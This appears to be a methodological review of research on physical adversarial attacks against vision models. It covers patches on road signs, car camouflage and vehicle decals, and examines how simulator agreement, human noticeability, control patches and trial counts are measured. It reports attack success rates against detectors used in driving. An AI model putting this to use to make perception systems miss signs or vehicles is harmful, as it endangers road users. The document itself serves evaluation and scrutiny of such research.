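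To check the system, Yuan and Zhang used seven real scenes with one object in each. Three scenes had a road sign (stop, slow or speed limit), and four had an everyday item (a binder, a laptop, an envelope or a book). The scenes averaged about 305 images each. Yuan and Zhang printed the patches, attached them to the objects and photographed each object from many positions. They estimated the camera's position for each photograph and rendered the reconstructed scene from the same position. A Vision Transformer classified both the photograph and the rendering, and an attack succeeded if the classifier gave the attacker's label.

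They compared AdvScene with flat image warping, which stretches and tilts the patch to match the view and pastes it onto a rendering of the clean scene. Both methods used the same patch and background.

| Distance | Angle from head-on | Photographs | Flat warping | AdvScene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | 0–15° | 62.57% | 50.02% | 58.55% |
| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.22% | 57.66% | 31.71% |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.19% | 59.85% | 0.00% |
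| 1–3 m | 0–15° | 60.71% | 44.47% | 63.74% |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 48.96% | 47.19% | 53.40% |
| 1–3 m | Over 45° | 66.89% | 55.60% | 61.63% |
| Over 3 m | 0–15° | 24.70% | 13.89% | 42.17% |
| Over 3 m | 15–45° | 20.24% | 8.33% | 34.79% |
| All photographs | All | 45.26% | 51.72% | 45.96% |

Yuan and Zhang define agreement as 100% minus the difference between the rendered and physical success rates. Over all photographs, agreement was 99.30% for AdvScene and 93.54% for flat warping. Warping made the largest error in close views at more than 45 degrees, where it predicted 59.85% success for patches that almost never worked. This was probably because the pasted patch still looked too front-facing.

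### What an overall agreement figure can hide

Overall agreement can be high because errors in opposite directions cancel out. AdvScene's estimates are too low in three rows of the table and too high in the other five, but the overall rates differ by only 0.7 points. With the eight rows weighted equally, average agreement is 93.7% for AdvScene and 81.0% for warping.

AdvScene's errors are largest beyond 3 metres, where it predicts about 1.7 times the real success rate. Flat warping is closer to the photographs in both of those rows. Yuan and Zhang suggest that errors in the reconstruction or the camera position matter more at that range because the objects cover fewer pixels.

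Even within one row, equal success rates do not mean that the same pictures succeed. Suppose a tester has 100 matched pairs, and the attack succeeds in 45 photographs and 46 renderings. Agreement by the formula is 99%, but each of these invented sets of results would produce it:

| Relation between the pictures | Both succeed | Only the photograph | Only the rendering | Neither | Pairs with the same outcome |
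|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest possible match | 45 | 0 | 1 | 54 | 99 |
| No relation | 21 | 24 | 25 | 30 | 51 |
| Worst possible match | 0 | 45 | 46 | 9 | 9 |

In the middle row, the renderings predict which photographs will succeed no better than random guessing. Yuan and Zhang could use their matched pairs to count how often a rendering and its photograph have the same outcome, but they report only the success rates. The differences between the rows of their results still show that AdvScene captures much of the effect of distance and angle.

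The check also covered only a targeted attack on one classifier. Yuan and Zhang applied AdvScene to 59 scenes from CO3D, a dataset of objects photographed from different angles, and 28 driving scenes from Waymo, using two more classifiers and two detectors. They limit their interpretation of the main findings to the near and medium distances where the check went well. But a car's camera normally sees a road sign from more than 3 metres away, so the check offers little support for the driving results.

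In each scene, they varied nine aspects of the view one at a time, with 91 values each and three noisy versions of every value, or 2,457 views in total. Such sweeps show how distance or angle alone affects a patch's success, but they can miss positions that are both distant and oblique. The attacks succeeded mostly at views near the anchor view. Expectation over transformation considerably widened the range of views at which they succeeded, and nearly all of the gain came from changes in geometry, such as scale and perspective.

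The non-printability score made little difference to the envelope. Because none of these patches were printed, the test could show that limiting the colours does not weaken the pattern, but not whether the limit helps the pattern survive printing.

### Twenty real approaches and one simulated one

*SoK* compares a simulator with real driving over a car's whole approach to a stop sign. The researchers attached a printed ShapeShifter pattern to a portable stop sign on a closed road and drove towards it at 10 mph from 300 feet (91 metres), filming with a phone on the windscreen. They recorded 20 approaches, with the sign in different places. They simulated one approach on a similar road because they reasoned that simulated results vary little between runs.

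A detector gave a confidence score for the sign in every frame. The researchers aligned the recordings at 20 scores per second and calculated Pearson's correlation (r) between the simulated approach and each real one. An r of 1 means that two series rise and fall together in exact proportion, and 0 means that they have no linear relation. The average r was 0.75, and the values ranged from 0.62 to 0.80. *SoK* concludes that the simulator is accurate enough for its purpose, at least for this type of attack.

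But a constant difference between two curves doesn't affect their correlation, though it can change which scores pass a detector's threshold. In the invented example below, the real scores are always 0.16 higher than the simulated ones, so the correlation is exactly 1. The threshold is 0.3, the one *SoK* used for this attack.

| Distance | Simulated score | Sign found in simulation | Real score | Sign found on the road |
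|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 0.04 | No | 0.20 | No |
| 40 m | 0.10 | No | 0.26 | No |
| 30 m | 0.16 | No | 0.32 | Yes |
| 20 m | 0.22 | No | 0.38 | Yes |
| 10 m | 0.28 | No | 0.44 | Yes |

The attack succeeds at all five distances in the simulator but at two of the five on the road. Based on the simulated scores, the car would never detect the sign, but the real car would detect it at 30 metres.

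Some of the correlation may also have nothing to do with the attack. A sign grows in the picture as the car approaches, both in the simulator and on the road, and this alone could make the two sets of scores follow a similar path. *SoK* does not report correlations for a clean sign, which would show how much of the 0.75 comes from the approach itself. It also does not correlate the real approaches with one another, which would show how close a match to expect. The correlations are all statistically significant, but an approach of about 20 seconds gives some 400 scores, and neighbouring scores are far from independent.

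Another comparison in *SoK* is more useful because it concerns whether attacks succeed. The researchers regenerated the ShapeShifter attack from its inventors' code and tested it in the simulator at the 15 combinations of distance and angle used in the original physical test. It succeeded at 12 positions, compared with 11 in the original, and the results differed only at 25 feet head-on. For RP2, the simulated success rate was 66.4%, close to the 63.5% measured outdoors by its inventors. These comparisons involve different prints and places, so part of the agreement could be luck.

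### From CARLA to a model car

Liu and colleagues transferred their camouflage from CARLA to a physical 1:18 scale model car, which they covered in printed matte film. They count an attack as successful when the detector's confidence in the car falls below 50%. The table divides the detectors into three groups, which are those used in the optimisation, convolutional networks, and vision transformers.

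| Detectors | CARLA | Scale model | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used in the optimisation | 76.81% | 65.71% | 11.1 points |
| Convolutional networks | 82.08% | 72.76% | 9.3 points |
| Vision transformers | 79.99% | 70.63% | 9.4 points |

The three groups stayed in the same order and the success rates fell by similar amounts, so CARLA was a reasonable guide to which detectors were easier to fool. Liu and colleagues say the rates fell mainly because CARLA's scenes do not precisely replicate those in the physical experiment.

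That is plausible, but the physical test also added a printer, film, a real camera and a miniature car. The mix of viewpoints may have mattered too. In CARLA, the researchers used a regular grid of eight distances, six elevations and 36 directions around the car, and found that attacks tended to do worse from the side. They describe the physical photographs only as covering diverse angles, distances and conditions. A larger share of side views among the photographs would lower the average even if CARLA were perfectly accurate.

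The size of the model car also limits how far the result applies to real cars. At this scale, the model looks as large from 28 centimetres as a real car does from 5 metres, and 2.2 metres corresponds to 40 metres. At such short range, parts of the model or background may be out of focus. A detector may also be less confident about a toy car, even without camouflage. Liu and colleagues show examples in which detectors recognise the uncamouflaged model, but do not report how often this happens, so some of the successes may not be due to the pattern.

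Liu and colleagues could test their explanation by reconstructing the physical scene and rendering the camouflaged model from the same camera positions as the photographs. If the success rates in the renders and photographs matched, the original scenes would probably account for the fall. If they did not, the print or the camera would be the more likely cause. Liu and colleagues plan to replicate real test environments with their renderer.

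### Validating a simulator before relying on it

The matched photographs used for AdvScene are a good basis for a general procedure. The additions below address the weaknesses in the checks described above.

1. Decide what the simulator is for. Ranking two attacks requires less accuracy than estimating how often one succeeds. Set the largest acceptable error for each combination of distance, angle and light before seeing any results.
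2. Photograph the real object clean, with a control patch and with the real patch. Cover the whole range that the simulation will cover, including distant and oblique views. Repeat some positions on another day.
3. Recreate those views with the same camera position, focal length, resolution and patch size. Use some of the photographs to adjust the simulator and keep the rest for the final check.
4. Compare the clean pictures first. If the model recognises the real object in 95% of photographs but only 70% of renderings, the simulator will exaggerate a hiding attack before anyone adds a patch.
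5. Run the same model, with the same threshold, on the patched pictures. For each combination of conditions, report both success rates and the number of pairs in which the outcomes agree.
6. Compare the simulator's errors with the differences between the two days of photographs. No simulator can be expected to match a photograph better than a repeat of that photograph does.
7. Include several attacks, among them a weak one and one that nobody optimised in this simulator. Otherwise, a simulator that makes every patch look successful could pass.
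8. Use the simulator only for the conditions and types of attack that passed. Repeat the check after a change of victim model, camera or rendering software.

Applying the limits from the first step can give a very different verdict from an overall figure. If the maximum allowed error were 10 percentage points, AdvScene would pass in six of its eight combinations of distance and angle and fail in the two beyond 3 metres. Flat warping would pass in only one, despite its overall agreement of 93.54%.

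## Measuring how noticeable an attack is to people

A patch that fools a model can still fail as an attack if somebody notices it and takes it down. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 48 papers on physical attacks, 20 of which described their attacks as natural or stealthy. Eleven of those 20 included no experiment to support the claim, and five included tests with people.

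### Four meanings of stealth

"Stealthy" can mean at least four things, and each needs its own test.

| Claim | What it means | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible | People cannot tell the altered object from the clean one | Show both and ask which one is altered |
| Natural | People see the pattern, but it looks as if it belongs there | Show one object at a time and ask for a rating, with clean and ordinarily decorated objects mixed in |
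| Unsuspected | People see the pattern but do not think of tampering | Give people another task, then ask what they noticed and how they explain it |
| Recognisable | People still identify the object correctly | Show the object briefly and ask what it is |

An attack can pass one of these tests and fail another. The black and white stickers that Eykholt and colleagues put on a stop sign are plainly visible, but a driver can still read the sign.

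Papers often conflate different claims about how noticeable an attack is. *bAdvertisement* (2022) hid a false speed limit in a lottery advertisement by changing a winning number from 35 to 30, and called the change "unobservable to humans". Anyone can read the new number, so the phrase probably means that nobody would suspect it. *The Outline of Deception* puts patches along the edges of signs, on the grounds that drivers look mainly at the numbers and arrows. Eye tracking could test this claim about attention.

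An appearing attack should not look like the target object to people, because a poster that people also take for a stop sign is just a fake stop sign. Ma and colleagues asked 121 people whether an image contained a real sign and whether the image was likely to appear in daily life. NDD and SIB are earlier examples of appearing attacks.

| Image | Contains a real sign | Likely in daily life |
|---|---|---|
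| Ordinary sign | 90% | Not reported |
| DiffSign | 21% | 41% |
| NDD with the word "STOP" | 68% | 63% |
| NDD without the word | 26% | 18% |
| SIB | 21% | 12% |

NDD with the word "STOP" would have ranked first in a survey that asked only about daily life, even though most people took it for a real sign. DiffSign's 41% is hard to judge without a figure for ordinary signs or posters.

### Numerical measures

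Surveys take time, so researchers often calculate how much the altered image differs from the clean one. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues, 2023) describes three pixel norms used to approximate human perception. L0 is the number of pixels that changed. L2 is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. L∞ is the largest change to any pixel, which Kurakin and colleagues limited to ε.

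The table applies the norms to three invented changes to a grey image of 200 × 200 pixels.

| Change | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel 4 levels darker | 40,000 | 800 | 4 |
| Every pixel 4 levels lighter or darker at random | 40,000 | 800 | 4 |
| An 8 × 8 square 100 levels darker | 64 | 800 | 100 |

A person would probably miss the even darkening, might see the random change as faint grain, and would notice the square at once. All three changes have the same L2 norm, and no norm differs between the first two.

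Structural similarity (SSIM) compares small matching windows of the two images. For windows x and y, its usual form is

SSIM = (2μ_x μ_y + c₁)(2σ_xy + c₂) / ((μ_x² + μ_y² + c₁)(σ_x² + σ_y² + c₂))

where μ is a window's average brightness and σ² its variance, a measure of contrast. The covariance σ_xy is high when light and dark fall in the same places in both windows, and c₁ and c₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. Identical images score 1. Learned perceptual distance (LPIPS) passes both images through a trained neural network and measures how much the network's internal responses differ. Identical images score 0.

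All these measures require a clean image that lines up with the altered one. They suit small digital changes, where the researcher has both files and only wants to know whether anyone could see the difference. Photos of printed stickers do not meet this requirement, because most pixels differ even between repeated shots of an unchanged scene, as Biton and colleagues found. L0 would therefore be large even without an attack.

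People on the road have no clean copy of the scene for comparison, so they judge whether a sticker looks out of place. A metric that compares images with and without the sticker doesn't measure this, and could give an adversarial patch much the same score as a parking permit of the same size.

### Hide and Seek

In *Hide and Seek*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) tested how well such measures predict what people notice. They applied 20 attacks to images from six datasets and scored the results with 24 measures. Half the attacks were ordinary adversarial examples and the rest were backdoor attacks, in which the attacker tampers with the model or its training data so that a trigger in an image later causes an error.

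Computer science students returned 1,526 questionnaires, each with 20 images or pairs of images. In one version, they judged whether two images side by side looked identical. In another, they saw three clean examples from the same dataset and then judged whether single images looked benign or suspicious. In the third, they judged single images without seeing examples first.

| Questionnaire | Altered images flagged | Clean images flagged | Difference |
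|---|---|---|---|
| Side by side | 75.9% | 5.2% | 70.7 points |
| Single images, with examples | 62.2% | 12.5% | 49.7 points |
| Single images, no examples | 67.9% | 23.7% | 44.2 points |

The students flagged more altered images without examples than with them. *Hide and Seek* treats this as evidence against the idea that people who don't know the dataset easily miss adversarial images. But the share of clean images flagged rose by 11 points, about twice the rise for altered images, so the students seem to have become more suspicious of all images rather than better at spotting attacks.

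Patches were the easiest to notice, with detection rates of 92.7% side by side and 89.0% with examples. Students noticed an Instagram colour filter in 98.6% of side-by-side comparisons but flagged only 33% to 39% of the filtered images when they saw each one alone.

The next table shows how closely four measures matched the students' detection rates. A rank correlation of 1 means that the measure and the detection rates rank the attacks in the same order, and 0 means no relation. The table leaves out the minus sign for SSIM, which falls as changes become more noticeable.

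| Measure | Side by side | With examples | No examples | Noise-based attacks only, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| L∞ | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| SSIM | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| LPIPS | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.81 |

The measures matched people's judgments best when people could compare the images directly, or when the attack spread faint noise over the whole image. L∞, the largest change to any pixel value, failed on the noise-based attacks, probably because most of them had the same limit of 8 out of 255. For other kinds of attack, including patches, the measures correlated only weakly with people's judgments.

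These results concern digital images. The patches were backdoor triggers, some only 4 × 4 pixels, pasted into image files, and many of the pictures were enlarged thumbnails. The students also knew to look for something suspicious, unlike a typical passer-by.

*IAP* (2025) tested whether 28 people with a machine learning background could notice the changes made by a digital patch method. They saw pairs of clean and altered images and picked out the altered one in 4.2% of pairs, compared with 94.5% for an older method. But they could also answer that both images looked clean, so someone with a vague impression did not have to guess. Making people choose left or right would be stricter, because those who saw no difference would be right about half the time, and a clearly higher score would show that people had perceived something.

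### Rating the naturalness of camouflaged cars

Li and colleagues built the Physical Attack Naturalness (PAN) dataset to test whether patterns on cars look natural. It contains 2,688 images from the CARLA simulator. Each car has a pattern from one of five published attacks, an ordinary painted design or no pattern. The images show the cars at several distances, angles and light levels.

The researchers recruited 126 people on a campus and showed them each image for 2.5 seconds while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. The participants then rated the image's naturalness from 1 to 5, with at least ten ratings per image. Clean cars averaged 3.93, and the most natural attack, MeshAdv, averaged 2.77. The clean-car average is a better baseline than a perfect 5, which would exaggerate how much the attack pattern reduced naturalness. The painted cars are a better baseline still, because they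 show how people rate a harmless design.

Participants generally rated an attack called UPC as more natural than AdvCam, but they rated AdvCam higher at 10 metres and from some angles. A survey that shows only one view of each attack could therefore favour either.

Naturalness ratings were lower when people's gaze was more concentrated or stayed more on the car. Li and colleagues suggest that guiding gaze away from the car could make an attack look more natural. But people tend to look at things that seem odd, so the car's unnatural look may have drawn their gaze. The DAS attack, which its inventors designed to escape human attention, did not produce a distinctive gaze pattern.

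Li and colleagues also trained a neural network, DPA, to predict the ratings from an image alone, partly by matching the areas it focuses on to the recorded gaze. On the simulated images, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the ratings, compared with 0.46 for SSIM and 0.11 for LPIPS. DPA's correlation fell to 0.43 on 504 real photographs, so it cannot yet replace a survey for printed patches. Attackers could also optimise a pattern to raise its DPA score, and the pattern might still look odd to people.

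### Two surveys by attack inventors

AdvCam and DAS were both evaluated in surveys run by their inventors. AdvCam, introduced in *Adversarial Camouflage* (Duan, Ma and colleagues, 2020), disguises its changes as stains, labels or other familiar patterns.

| | AdvCam survey | DAS survey |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 130 crowd workers | 106 people on a crowdsourcing platform |
| Images | Digitally altered photographs | Rendered cars with camouflage |
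| Naturalness question | "Natural and realistic", or not | Score from 1 to 10 |
| Result for the new attack | 80.7% | 60.4% |
| Results for other attacks | 19.0% and 77.3% | 39.6% to 43.4% |
| Other question | None reported | Choose what the camouflage is from eight options |

AdvCam's 80.7% and DAS's 60.4% don't show that AdvCam looks more natural. AdvCam's survey offered a yes-or-no choice. The DAS percentages match whole numbers of participants, such as 64 of 106, so they seem to be the shares who scored the camouflage above some cut-off. The description of the DAS survey doesn't give the cut-off, and a different one could change all four DAS results.

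In the DAS survey's other question, 49.6% chose the right answer for DAS. The survey left out an attack whose pattern depicts nothing, so the question seems to be about what the pattern depicts, such as a smiling face. If so, the answers don't show whether people still recognised the car.

Neither survey gives a result for clean images, so readers can't tell whether 80.7% is close to what an ordinary photograph would score.

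The AdvCam study also shows that an attack can be less noticeable in a digital image than in print. The crowd workers rated images as natural 77.3% of the time when they were altered by PGD, an attack that makes small changes to many pixels, with each pixel's change limited to 16 out of 255. Duan and colleagues had to raise that limit to 128 to make a printed PGD pattern that the classifier classified as a street sign, which made the pattern much easier to see. The survey covered only the digital images, so its result for PGD does not apply to the print.

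### Tests with drivers

Drivers have other things to look at and do not expect an attack. Zhang, Chen and Xiong (2023), in *Human Drivers' Situation Awareness of Autonomous Driving Under Physical-world Attacks*, surveyed 100 US car owners online without telling them that some images showed attacks. The participants saw clean and altered images of a stop sign and a road. They were less sure that the altered images showed a stop sign or clear lane lines.

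Each participant then watched an 11-second simulation in which an attack made a self-driving car overshoot a stop sign or swerve into a truck. On average, participants did not attribute either event to a deliberate attack. Some said the patch on the road was ice or water. This supports the claim that people can see an attack without suspecting it, at least when the pattern resembles everyday damage or dirt.

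The researchers also treat participants' expectation that the car's software would cope with the altered images as evidence that they were unaware of the attacks. This evidence is weaker, because a person could recognise tampering and still trust the software to read the sign.

*Avara* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) put 60 people in a virtual reality car and tracked their eye movements and when they took over the driving. The equipment cost less than $2,000. Of seven altered stop signs, the one that imitated a projected-light attack drew the most visual attention, more than the sticker attack of Eykholt and colleagues. The researchers found that widely used numerical measures did not adequately reflect what drivers perceived. However, eye movements alone don't show suspicion, because a driver may look longer at a bright sign without thinking anyone has altered it.

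### Designing a human test

A sound study starts with one of the four claims and tests people and the model with the same printed object. If the researchers soften the colours for the survey, they have to measure the attack's success again.

1. Prepare a clean object, one with ordinary graffiti or stickers, one with a control patch and one with the adversarial patch. *FIGhost* (2025), a paper on attacks with fluorescent ink, grades real graffiti by how common its subject is, how many colours it has, where it sits, how much of the sign it covers and how far it interferes with reading. Testers can use these properties to choose graffiti that resembles the patch.
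2. Recruit people who don't know the purpose of the study, and show each person only one version of the object. Anyone who sees two versions of the same sign will start looking for differences.
3. Give them a normal task, such as driving in a simulator or watching for hazards. At 50 km/h, a car covers the last 60 metres before a sign in 4.3 seconds, and the driver looks at the sign for only part of that time.
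4. Begin with open questions about what they saw and whether anything was unusual. Then ask what sign it was and how they explain any marks. Mention tampering only at the end, because the word itself creates suspicion.
5. Report the answers for all four versions. If 30% suspect tampering with the patch and 28% with ordinary graffiti, the optimised pattern has added little suspicion.

Tests on a screen also have to show the object at the right size, because a photograph that fills the screen shows details that a driver would not see. The object's width on the screen should be its real width multiplied by the viewer's distance from the screen and divided by the simulated distance. For someone sitting 70 cm away, a 76 cm stop sign at 30 metres should be 1.8 cm wide.

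Online studies need checks for careless answers. *Hide and Seek* tried using paid crowd workers, but the workers called about half the pairs different, whether the two images were identical or completely unlike, so the researchers dropped that part of the study. Researchers should also choose the number of people and printed objects as carefully as the number of trials in a test of the model.

A study should also measure attack success and suspicion at the same distances. The last column of the invented example below assumes that the two are independent at each distance.

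| Distance | Attack fools the model | People suspect tampering | Attack works and raises no suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 20% | 5% | 19% |
| 15 m | 60% | 30% | 42% |
| 5 m | 95% | 80% | 19% |

A paper that reported 95% success and 5% suspicion would be combining the success rate at 5 metres with the suspicion rate at 30 metres. The attack works unnoticed at most 42% of the time at any single distance.

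## Controls, trial counts and selective reporting

In a test with people, a sign with ordinary graffiti shows how much suspicion any marking would raise. Tests of a model need a similar baseline, because anything stuck on a car or a sign covers part of it and can cause errors even without an adversarial pattern. A success rate can also mislead if it comes from too few independent trials, or if the researchers reported only the best of many results.

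### Control patches and net success

The tester measures the attack success rate (ASR) with the adversarial patch and with an unoptimised control patch of the same size and position, and subtracts:

net success = ASR with the adversarial patch − ASR with the control patch

If an adversarial patch hides a car in 40% of trials and a plain grey square hides it in 30%, the patch's net success is 10 percentage points. Reporting only the 40% would make the pattern's effect look four times as large as it is.

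The measured effect of an adversarial patch depends on which control the tester uses. In digital tests, Zhu and colleagues compared their patch with white, grey and random-noise patches. On one set of photographs, the mean average precision of the Faster R-CNN detector was 32.61% with the white patch, 41.21% with noise and 22.69% with the adversarial patch. The adversarial pattern therefore lowered precision by 9.9 points compared with white and by 18.5 points compared with noise.

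Testers should choose the control before they see any results, or use several and compare the attack with the strongest control. Cutting the adversarial patch into blocks and rearranging them gives a demanding control because it keeps the patch's colours and overall brightness.

### A patch limited to one printer's colours

Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (September 2026) used size-matched controls throughout *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, a study of decals on vehicles seen from above. They also measured which colours their printer could produce, instead of relying on a generic list. They printed a chart of 216 colours, scanned it and compared each result with the colour they had requested. The median difference was 14.4 on a scale where people can barely see a difference of 1. The printed colours were on average 46% less vivid than the requested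 ones.

The researchers then optimised two patches with identical settings except for the palette. One patch could use colours spaced evenly across the digital range, and the other could use only colours from the printed chart. They repeated each optimisation from three random starting points and tested the patches digitally, in images of a simulated city. They attacked four detectors and seven segmentation models, which label every pixel as vehicle or something else. The table gives average success rates for some of these models, before subtracting the control.

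| Model | Type | Evenly spaced palette | Printer's palette |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3-R101 | Segmentation | 65.5% | 77.5% |
| SegFormer-B0 | Segmentation | 10.6% | 14.7% |
| CLIPSeg, asked for "a car" | Segmentation from a text prompt | 55.3% | 43.4% |
| FCOS | Detector | 6.6% | 5.6% |
| YOLOv8n | Detector | 6.2% | 4.4% |

Limiting the patch to printable colours made it stronger against three segmentation models and weaker against CLIPSeg and two detectors. The other five models showed no clear difference. In the first optimisation run, patches limited to printable colours had done better against all six segmentation models that don't use a text prompt, but after repeat runs this held for only three.

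Even those three results are tentative. The researchers treated a difference as clear if all three runs with one palette beat all three with the other. Six runs can be split into two groups of three in ten ways, so this would happen by chance one time in ten.

Shrestha and colleagues optimised eleven more patches to check why the printer's palette helped. Neither its duller colours nor its smaller number of colours, the two reasons they had suspected, explained the benefit. Patches made with three random palettes, which had the same number of colours and similar lightness and vividness, had success rates of 3.5%, 11.3% and 13.6% against SegFormer-B0. The palettes differed mainly in hue, so the particular hues seem to matter, though the researchers don't know why. The printer's palette may have contained effective hues by chance.

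The control was an unoptimised decal of the same size. The detector results below come from the first optimisation run with each palette.

| Detector | Control decal | Evenly spaced palette | Printer's palette | Control as a share of the attack's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | 3.4% | 5.3% | 5.1% | 64% to 67% |
| Faster R-CNN | 1.1% | 3.2% | 2.9% | 34% to 38% |
| FCOS | 4.9% | 6.8% | 5.3% | 72% to 92% |
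| YOLOv8n | 3.7% | 6.3% | 4.1% | 59% to 90% |

The paper attributes between half and nine tenths of the raw success against detectors to simply having an object on the vehicle. Its figures support this for three detectors, but for Faster R-CNN the share is about a third. Net success did not exceed 2.6 points on any detector.

The control had much less effect on most of the segmentation models. It defeated SegFormer-B0 in 0.1% of the images in which that model found the vehicle without a decal, compared with 12.7% for the patch in the printer's colours. CLIPSeg was an exception, because the control defeated it in about a third of the images in which it found the vehicle without a decal. The largest net success, 59.6 points on DeepLabv3-R101, applies only to the 27% of images in which that model found the vehicle without a decal.

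### Which trials are independent

Two trials are independent if the result of one does not help to predict the result of the other. Frames from a single approach to a sign have too much in common to be independent, so 300 frames from one approach provide much less evidence about an attack than 300 approaches would.

Suppose a car makes ten approaches and records 100 frames in each. The attack fools the model in every frame of eight approaches and in no frame of the other two. The success rate is 80%. Treating all 1,000 frames as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about 77% to 83%. But the test amounts to eight successes in ten trials, for which the interval is 44% to 97%.

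Results can vary at several levels, and a test measures the variation only at the levels it repeats.

| Level | What can differ between repeats |
|---|---|
| Patch | The pattern that the optimisation happens to find |
| Print | Ink, paper and mounting |
| Object | The shape and colour of the car, sign or person |
| Site | Background, weather and light |
| Camera | Lens, sensor and image processing |
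| Run | Speed, path and timing of one approach |
| Frame | Noise and small movements |

Thirty approaches to one print show how reliably that print works, but another print of the same patch may do worse. Five approaches to each of six prints take the same amount of driving and also show how much prints differ.

To calculate an interval from grouped data, a tester can resample whole groups:

1. Choose the groups that the claim is about. For a claim about future approaches to this print, each approach is a group. For a claim about future prints, each print is a group, with all its approaches.
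2. Draw groups at random until there are as many as in the original test. The same group may come up more than once.
3. Pool the frames from the drawn groups and calculate the success rate. For net success, keep each group's control runs with its attack runs.
4. Repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval.

Resampling by group works poorly with few groups. For their simulated tests, Shrestha and colleagues resampled by vehicle but had only three vehicles, so one resample in nine consisted of the same vehicle three times. Their 95% interval could therefore exclude zero only if the effect appeared on every vehicle. With so few groups, a paper should also report the result for each one.

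Resampling fails completely when every group has the same result. If all 15 trials succeed, every resample has a success rate of 100%, and the interval has no width.

### Exact bounds for small tests

An exact binomial bound works even when all trials succeed or all fail. If the true success rate is p, the chance that n independent trials all succeed is pⁿ. The lower bound at 95% confidence is the value of p at which this chance is 5%:

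lowest plausible rate = 0.05^(1/n)

If all n trials fail, the same reasoning applies to the failure rate, 1 − p:

highest plausible rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

These bounds are one-sided. They limit the true rate from below after a perfect score and from above after a complete failure.

| Trials | All succeed: the true rate could be as low as | All fail: the true rate could be as high as |
|---|---|---|
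| 3 | 37% | 63% |
| 10 | 74% | 26% |
| 15 | 82% | 18% |
| 29 | 90% | 10% |
| 59 | 95% | 5% |

Three passes in a car that all give the same result are weak evidence of what a fourth would show. When some trials succeed and others fail, the one-sided 95% lower confidence bound on the true success rate is the rate that would give a 5% chance of at least as many successes as were observed. For eight successes in ten trials, this bound is 49%.

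The formulas assume that the trials are independent and were run under the conditions the claim covers. The black and white stickers on Eykholt and colleagues' stop sign fooled the US classifier from all 15 positions. The 82% bound would be too generous if applied to other prints or streets, because the researchers photographed one sign from positions they had chosen.

### Twenty-one failures on model vehicles

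Shrestha and colleagues also tested their decal physically, on two die-cast model vehicles. They photographed each vehicle with and without the decal, from short distances that made it look as it would from a drone. They took 24 pairs of photographs in three kinds of light. RetinaNet found the vehicle in 23 of the 24 photographs without a decal.

For 21 of the pairs, the simulated altitude was within the range of the digital tests. The detector still found the vehicle with the decal in all 21, so the attack never succeeded. The upper bound is the value of p that solves

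(1 − p)²¹ = 0.05

which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/21) = 0.133. The decal's true success rate in such photographs could therefore be as high as 13.3%.

The paper gives a simulated success rate of 0.121 for views from almost directly above. If the physical rate were also 0.121, the chance of 21 failures in a row would be 0.879²¹, or 6.7%. This is above the 5% limit, so the test does not rule out that the decal works as well physically as in simulation. It is also unclear where the 0.121 comes from. It doesn't appear in the paper's tables, and the paper says elsewhere that all four detectors stayed between 0.00 and 0.11 at every viewing angle.

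The 0.133 bound also treats all 21 pairs as independent, although they come from only seven poses. When the researchers analysed changes in confidence scores, they grouped the pairs by pose. Applying the same grouping to the success rate leaves seven independent failures:

1 − 0.05^(1/7) = 0.35

If the true rate were 0.121, there would be a 41% chance of seven failures in a row. For a claim about other vehicles, the test has only two independent objects, so the bound rises to 0.78.

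A single group can create an apparent effect, as the confidence scores show. The decal lowered confidence by an average of 0.024, with an interval of 0.001 to 0.067, which excludes zero. But confidence fell by an average of 0.150 in one pose and by no more than 0.012 on average in any of the other six. Without that one pose, the overall average was 0.003. The researchers treat the effect as an anomaly.

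The paper excludes three pairs because the camera was too close, which put the simulated altitude below the range of the digital tests. The detector had found the clean vehicle in two of the three, and the decal hid it in one of those two. Including those two pairs would give one success in 23 and an upper bound of 0.19 on the success rate. The paper says that altitude was the only reason for the exclusion, and it describes the three pairs, so readers can calculate the result with or without them.

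The researchers estimate that distinguishing a rate of 0.121 from zero would take about 100 pairs. In simulation, the decal had worked best against segmentation models, but they could not test this physically because the segmentation model they tried found the clean vehicle well enough in only 5 of the 24 photographs.

### Choosing the best result

If researchers try many patches and report only the best one, the reported success rate is probably higher than the patch's true rate, because the best result is usually partly due to luck. Suppose 20 patches each have a true success rate of 50% and each gets ten trials. The chance that at least one patch succeeds eight or more times is about two in three. A paper that reported only that patch would give a success rate of at least 80%.

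The same happens when researchers choose the best site, camera or video clip after seeing the results. The chosen example still proves that the attack can work. To estimate how often it works, the researchers have to test the chosen patch in new trials and exclude the trials they used to choose it.

In *DARTS*, Sitawarin and colleagues disclose that they made hundreds of altered images, chose two of each kind that did well in simulation, and drove past printed versions. They report the average result of the two signs for the classifier they had attacked, but only the better sign's result for the transfer attack on a second classifier. The drive-by rates below count only frames with a detected sign.

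| Kind of sign | Images made | Transfer attack, digital | Original classifier, drive-by (average of two) | Transfer attack, drive-by (best sign) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered traffic signs | 440 | 7.14% | 92.82% | 96.68% |
| Altered logos | 140 | 14.28% | 52.50% | 32.73% |
| Custom signs | 180 | 3.33% | 96.51% | 97.71% |

The results for traffic signs and custom signs compare the better of two signs for the transfer attack with the average of two for the attack on the original classifier. This favours the transfer attack, which appears to do slightly better. The digital results suggest that few of the images would have transferred. A rate of 97.71% for one custom sign shows that a sign this effective can exist, but it is little evidence about the other 179.

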